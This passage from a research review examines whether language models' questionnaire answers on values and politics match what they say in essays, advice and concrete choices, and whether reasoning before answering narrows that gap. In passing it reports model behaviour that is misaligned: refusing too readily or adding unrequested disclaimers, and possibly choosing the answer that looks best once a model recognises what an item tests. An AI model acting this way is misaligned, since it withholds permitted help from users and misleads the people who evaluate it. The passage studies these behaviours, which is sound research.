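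Neutral answers were the hardest to learn. The models scored best on the Swiss data, which had only "yes" and "no" answers, and worst on the American respondents, many of whom often chose a neutral answer. The Swiss models also tended towards the political centre. Those trained on right-wing candidates were more left-wing than the candidates, and those trained on left-wing and centrist candidates were more right-wing and more conservative.

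In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B disagreed before training that it is no big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others, on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal chance. After training on a right-wing respondent's answers, it agreed. Its rationale still appealed to opportunity for everyone, but now argued that some inequality is inevitable and gives people a reason to work hard. The survey recorded only the respondent's answers, not their reasons, so the reward doesn't measure whether the respondent would have argued this way.

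Other researchers build the reasoning backwards from the answer even more openly. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives a model the most popular answer in a demographic group and asks for an explanation that reaches this answer only at the end. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) samples reasoning from a model until it arrives at a country's answer to a World Values Survey question, then trains the model on the successful attempts. After such training, a close match with human answers is evidence that the training worked, but not evidence about the values the model had before or about what a reasoning prompt would do to a model without this training.

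Rewarding exact matches also favours giving everyone the majority answer when one model has to represent a whole group and the prompt doesn't show who holds which view. If 60% of a group agrees with an item and 40% disagrees, a model that always agrees matches 60% of people, while a model that agrees 60% of the time matches only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, added a second reward to counter this. The reward equals the share of the group that chose an option minus that option's share of the model's recent answers. If the model agrees 80% of the time in the example, each further "agree" lowers its reward by 0.20 and each "disagree" raises it by 0.20. They trained Qwen3-4B to reason and then answer American opinion questions in the role of a described respondent. Compared with training on exact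 matches alone, adding this reward cut the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers by 34.5% for new respondents on the training questions and by 14.6% on new questions. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 52% and 53%.

Their results also show that a predictor can do well on a distance measure without distinguishing between groups. One predictor ignored the descriptions and gave every group, including Republicans and Democrats, the same overall distribution. Its divergence from the human answers was 0.007, about a tenth of the trained model's 0.068.

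## Agreement with what the model says in open-ended text

Most people encounter a model's opinions in open-ended text, such as advice, draft speeches or replies to questions, so a questionnaire value score is useful to them only if it predicts what the model says there. It is still unclear whether reasoning before answering improves this prediction, because researchers have often measured the gap between questionnaire answers and free text but have rarely varied the model's reasoning on the questionnaire.

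### Multiple choice against essays

Röttger and colleagues set the pattern for later comparisons by testing models from 2023 on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. They first showed ten models each proposition with its four options, without telling them to pick one. A version of Mistral 7B chose an option most often, for 75.8% of the propositions, while Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the replies that contained no valid choice. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals.

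They then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user's grandmother would die. Mistral 7B now chose an option every time, but the GPT-4 versions still hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing once the prompt threatened consequences.

For the essay setting, the researchers kept GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, two of the models that complied most. Ten prompts asked for a blog post, an opinion piece, a podcast contribution or a similar text on each proposition. Every prompt also told the model to take a clear stance, so the essays were less constrained than questionnaire answers but not fully open-ended. GPT-4 coded each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Two of the researchers coded 200 texts by hand, and GPT-4's codes matched theirs for 99% of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's.

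The majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in the essays on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. It never changed the other way. Random noise would have produced some changes in each direction, so at least one of the formats must be biased. Perhaps the models tend to accept a statement when they see a list of labels (survey researchers call this acquiescence), or to argue against a proposition when they write an essay. The hand-coded sample, in which 79% of the texts disagreed, fits the second explanation, but the experiment can't rule out the first.

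The essays also looked more right-wing and more libertarian. About two thirds of the changes on the economic axis went rightwards, and 84.6% (GPT-3.5) and 69.2% (Mistral) of those on the social axis went towards the libertarian end. But every reversal turned an "agree" into a "disagree", so its political direction depended on which side the proposition took. A general tendency to disagree could therefore produce this shift without any change in the model's politics.

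Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a measure that cancels such habits. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey and added a paraphrase and a politically opposite version of each. Eleven models responded, mostly in free text, and a classifier coded the responses. For the left-wing and the right-wing statements separately, the bias is the share of agreeing answers minus the share of disagreeing ones, and the total is

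$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

Negative scores mean a left lean. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0. One that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and rejects 20%, but agrees with 30% of right-wing ones and rejects 60%, scores (−0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.4. Instruction-tuned models still scored left of centre, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole lean. For some models, including GPT-3.5, the Political Compass items exaggerated the lean compared with the World Values Survey items. The researchers dropped about a third of the responses because the classifier was less than 90% confident about them. These were probably the more hedged ones.

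### Free text from newer models

The gap has persisted in later models, though its size depends on what counts as a match. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five differently worded multiple-choice questions, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment for a quotation of the post. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled each text as support, opposition, neutral or unsure.

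The detailed comparison used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 posts. The researchers kept the 1,460 posts on which at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. On these posts, the multiple-choice stance matched the written reply in 59.8% of cases and the quotation comment in 55.4%. The reply and the comment seem to have matched each other in 75.8% (the paper assigns this figure to multiple choice and the comment, but it has already given 55.4% for that pair). A questionnaire can't be expected to match free text much better than one piece of free text matches another, so it is fairer to compare the 55–60% with about 76% than with 100%.

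Coding errors explain only a little of the disagreement between formats. In a check on 35 posts, the coding model was right about 31 replies and 28 comments, so formats with identical stances would still have appeared to match 80% to 89% of the time. Two people then read the three answers to each of 30 posts on which the formats disagreed. They found three coding errors in the 90 answers, but 22 cases in which the tested model had agreed or disagreed only weakly or with qualifications. Much of the disagreement is therefore between a firm label and a hedged text, and a smaller part is between opposite positions. All five refusals came from the multiple-choice format.

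*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking Schwartz's ten values in eight open models. The first used the models' answers to two Schwartz questionnaires. The second used the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to 104 real user queries. An earlier study had linked each reply to particular values using ratings from 681 people. The two questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the ranking from the replies correlated with them at only 0.31 and 0.28. For individual models, the correlation between the reply and questionnaire rankings ranged from −0.11 to 0.72.

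The correlation may be weak partly because the reply method is noisy. Which value an item belonged to explained about 53% of the variation in questionnaire answers, but only about 4% of the variation in the replies' probabilities, no more than a random grouping would. A ranking based on those probabilities would correlate weakly with anything. The models also did not write the replies themselves, and the published rule links a reply to a value by the size of a correlation regardless of its sign, so a reply that tradition-minded people rejected could count as expressing tradition.

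Two further studies make it harder to blame the questionnaires alone:

- Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of 2,500 texts they had written. Verbosity was the exception, at 0.40. These are habits of style and conduct more than values, but the weak match can't come from questions designed for people.
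- Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions on everyday dilemmas with longer responses of 5, 10 or 20 arguments from five model families. The value preferences in the short and long responses correlated weakly, and so did the preferences in long responses of different lengths. The researchers inferred preferences from the order of the arguments, having told the models to put their preferred ones first, which ordinary writing doesn't require.

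*GYROval* (2026), which reviews the dispute over answer formats, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

### Choices on concrete cases

Other studies ask the model to make a decision instead of writing an essay. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses two terms from economics. Stated preferences are the principles a model endorses in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences are the principles its choices imply in detailed situations.

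Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had ten models complete a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, where each action served a different value. The value profiles from the questionnaire and from the choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people, so the weak link isn't peculiar to language models. All ten models made almost identical choices (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and their average correlated with the human average at 0.99. Everyone chose from the same options, and some values may yield more sensible advice on Reddit dilemmas, so the choices may partly reflect the options whatever the chooser's priorities.

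*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summary of each referendum, asked for a yes or no, and excluded one model that refused almost every time. On the questionnaire, models agreed most with left-wing parties, while on the referendums most were closest to the centre. For each of the eight remaining models, Barmettler measured the correlation between how far right a party stands and how often the model agreed with it. This averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. The models' questionnaire positions didn't predict their votes (correlation −0.25, *p* = 0.55), though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong link.

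Both Swiss prompts required the model to answer with only an option, so free text cannot have caused the difference. The prompts differed in subject matter and scale. One offered four options on general proposals, and the other offered two on specific laws. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) kept the subject matter close by deriving its scenarios from the questionnaire statements, and the models' self-reports still predicted their behaviour poorly.

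Agreement also depends on the answer options. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer the abstract questions neutrally brought their stated rankings much closer to their forced choices on concrete cases, because it removed weak preferences from the data. When models could answer neutrally on the concrete cases, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

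### How reasoning could narrow the gap, or fail to

A model that reasons before answering writes several sentences before giving its digit, and these may resemble what it would write for a user. If the reasoning reaches the same position as an essay would, and the digit matches that position, the value score should move towards the model's open-ended stance. Libovický argues for reasoning prompts because of this resemblance to ordinary chat.

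But a trace on a questionnaire item differs from an essay because the prompt has already listed the options, and the model uses the trace to choose among them. An essay on the festival item can end with "it depends on what else the town needs", but the trace has to end with a number from 1 to 5, and the Political Compass Test has no neutral option. The trace may therefore leave out the qualifications that separated hedged texts from firm labels in the study by Osman and colleagues.

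Reasoning also gives a model a chance to work out what a question is meant to measure. Song and colleagues showed models a single questionnaire item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measured that value. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.7 for the two Schwartz questionnaires and 0.10 for the replies to user queries. A model that recognises an item as a test of benevolence could use its reasoning to pick the answer that looks best, but it would have no such cue when advising a user. Whether models do this more when they reason is untested.

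Finally, reasoning may not change the score. If the model has already settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, as Cox and colleagues found for many questions about social acceptability, the score after reasoning will be as far from the model's essays as the direct score was.

### VALDI: reasoning before the advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested a related idea with a framework they call VALDI, which measures how well a model's advice agrees with the values it states. It uses 4,941 requests for guidance, each a dilemma that a person might type into a chatbot, and sets the model three tasks:

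1. For each dilemma, the model marks whether each of Schwartz's ten values should be encouraged (+1), treated neutrally (0) or discouraged (−1) when advising this user. It does so without any reasoning step.
2. It writes advice to the user straight away.
3. It writes a reasoning trace in four steps, then the advice.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then detects which values are present in the advice, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the advice encourages or discourages each of them. Values that the advice doesn't address count as neutral.

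The researchers compare the stated marks with the coded advice using macro-F1, the measure that Ahnert and colleagues used for survey predictions, here averaged over the three marks. For each mark,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the values that have this mark in both places, *FP* those that have it only in the advice and *FN* those that have it only among the stated marks. As an invented example, suppose a model marks five values to encourage, four as neutral and one to discourage, and its advice encourages three of the five and touches nothing else. Seven of the ten marks match. The F1 is 6/8 = 0.75 for "encourage", 8/11 = 0.73 for "neutral" and 0 for "discourage", so macro-F1 is 0.49.

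These are the results on the same 500 dilemmas for every model. Random marks would score between 0.28 and 0.31.

| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after four steps | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 | 0.028 |

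Reasoning moved the advice away from the stated values in three models and towards them in one. Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for the failure in which a model discusses the values it endorses while reasoning, then gives advice that departs from them. On the full set of dilemmas, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.451 to 0.422. Its average distance from its stated marks grew from 0.1685 to 0.1785 on a scale with a maximum of 1, a small effect equivalent to one value moving by one step in every five dilemmas. The exception, Gemini 3 Flash, is the newest of the four models. It may have done some reasoning even before its "straight away" advice, as it may have before its instant verdicts in Madur's study.

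The automatic coding adds uncertainty. On 240 hand-coded examples, its agreement with human coding had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human coders reached 0.81 with each other when judging the stance on each value. Coding errors that affect advice written with and without reasoning equally would lower both scores without changing the direction of the difference. But if advice written after reasoning is harder to code, the errors could produce part of the drop. The *p*-values don't account for this because they reflect only chance differences between dilemmas.

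Another possible cause is that the advice leaves values out. In the worked example, the advice lost points for omitting two of the values that the model wanted to encourage, though it contradicted none of them. Reasoning could have lowered the advice's score in the same way by making it more focused. The researchers' breakdown for GPT-4o gives some support to this explanation. Self-oriented values such as stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the trace but not in the advice, while security and universalism carried over more often. The researchers suggest that training for safe and socially acceptable output filters the final text more than the trace.

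Their attempt at a repair supports that reading, since reasoning that contained the right values didn't guarantee advice that reflected them. Other models compared a draft with the stated marks and rewrote it to fit. Rewriting the advice up to twice raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.451 to 0.577. Rewriting only the reasoning and then generating the advice from it gave 0.431 to 0.444, compared with 0.432 when the reasoning was not rewritten. The same coding system guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favours the rewritten versions, but people comparing texts blind also preferred the rewritten advice in about two thirds of the cases where they had a preference.

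VALDI has models reason when they give advice but collects their stated values as direct answers. Testing whether a questionnaire becomes a better guide to free text when the model reasons first requires the opposite arrangement. The results do show that a model's position in its reasoning trace can differ from its position in its reply, and a score taken after reasoning follows the trace.

### The missing experiment

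No published study appears to have added reasoning to a value questionnaire and checked whether the scores moved closer to the model's open-ended stance on the same items. The closest is Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked three small models gender-related questions in multiple-choice, agreement-scale and open-ended formats. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in open text, partly because models more often declined to take a position when they wrote freely. The researchers varied the instruction about reasoning ("Explain your reasoning" or "Do not explain your reasoning") only for the open questions, where it had a modest effect. The instruction to explain did not require models to do so before answering.

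A direct test would use one set of items and collect answers in separate conversations under four conditions: direct answering, reasoning with the options in view, reasoning before the options appear, and free text written for realistic requests. The free text should come with no order to pick a side. People who haven't seen the questionnaire answers would code it, with "no clear position" among the codes, and any automatic coder would have to match them. If *dᵢ* is the average direct answer to item *i*, *rᵢ* the average answer after reasoning and *eᵢ* the average coded position of the texts, the improvement from reasoning is

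$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(|d_i - e_i| - |r_i - e_i|\bigr)$$

A positive Δ means that reasoning brought the questionnaire score closer to the score of the model's open-ended text. In the festival example, reasoning lowered the mean from 3.70 to 3.43. This shrinks the gap from 0.40 to 0.13 if the model's essays average 3.30, but widens it from 0.10 to 0.37 if they average 3.80. A shift in the score is therefore not enough to show whether reasoning improved or reduced agreement with free text.

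The comparison needs many runs, because random error moves an average away from its target more often than towards it. Scores vary more from run to run after reasoning, so with few runs reasoning would look worse than it is. Each item needs an opposite version, since a tendency to agree with any statement could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in values. The essays need several kinds of prompt, and the researcher should compare essays from different prompts to see how closely a questionnaire could possibly match them. The researcher should also report separately the items on which the essays take no position, because leaving them out would keep only the cases where the text can be labelled with a position.

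The condition that withholds the answer options until the model has reasoned would show whether seeing them causes the gap between questionnaire scores and essays. If the scores match the essays only in that condition, the options are influencing the model's reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues used a similar method, collecting free text and then classifying it, but they used it to predict survey respondents' answers.

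### Which format shows the model's stance

Researchers who prefer free text argue that it resembles real use. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open answers to its rating scales for that reason, and to avoid relying only on an agree-or-disagree format, which invites acquiescence. Röttger and colleagues agree that open formats are better suited in principle, since a model can express ambivalence in them. But in their study, changing only the essay prompt, for example from a blog post to a podcast, led Mistral to both agree and disagree with 10 propositions, and GPT-3.5 with 13. Multiple-choice answers were less stable, with 14 and 23 such propositions, but neither format seems to reveal a fixed opinion that the other hides.

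They also doubt that "the values of the model" refers to one thing. Some theorists describe a language model as a role-player that can produce many characters, and on that view no format can uncover a single set of values. The counter-argument is that developers train chat models towards particular default positions, which can be measured. Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between these views, since the models gave the same answer under every prompt on some propositions and varying answers on others.

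Questionnaires are inexpensive and allow direct comparison with people, whose questionnaire answers also predict their choices only modestly. Free-text answers need coding, and Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that a weak bias signal in them may reflect the coding as much as the model. They conclude that what matters is which behaviour is most relevant to a given use. Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend using tests that match what users are likely to do and limiting claims to the setting tested.

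There is some evidence that questionnaire items predict a model's behaviour better when they are about that specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models broad personality items and items about one specific behaviour, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" before a card game with risky choices. They then measured the behaviour in the same conversation. In the three tasks that involved deliberate choices, the specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, similar to the figure for people, while the broad items correlated at 0.07 or less.

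But when the researchers moved the behaviour to a new conversation, the link largely disappeared for sycophancy (going along with other people's wrong answers), though it survived for some other behaviours. Part of the match had come from having the model's earlier answers in the context. A questionnaire and an essay in one conversation would agree for the same reason, and a long reasoning trace left in the context would probably strengthen the effect. That agreement may not carry over to ordinary use, where people ask a chatbot for advice without first having it fill in a questionnaire.

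A score validated for political essays does not justify calling a model left-wing in general, so each new use of the score needs its own check. A researcher simulating survey respondents should judge reasoning by how closely the model's answers then match people's answers, regardless of what the model would write in an essay. A researcher who wants to predict what users read should collect open-ended text using the same thinking setting as those users, then test which way of answering the questionnaire best matches that text.
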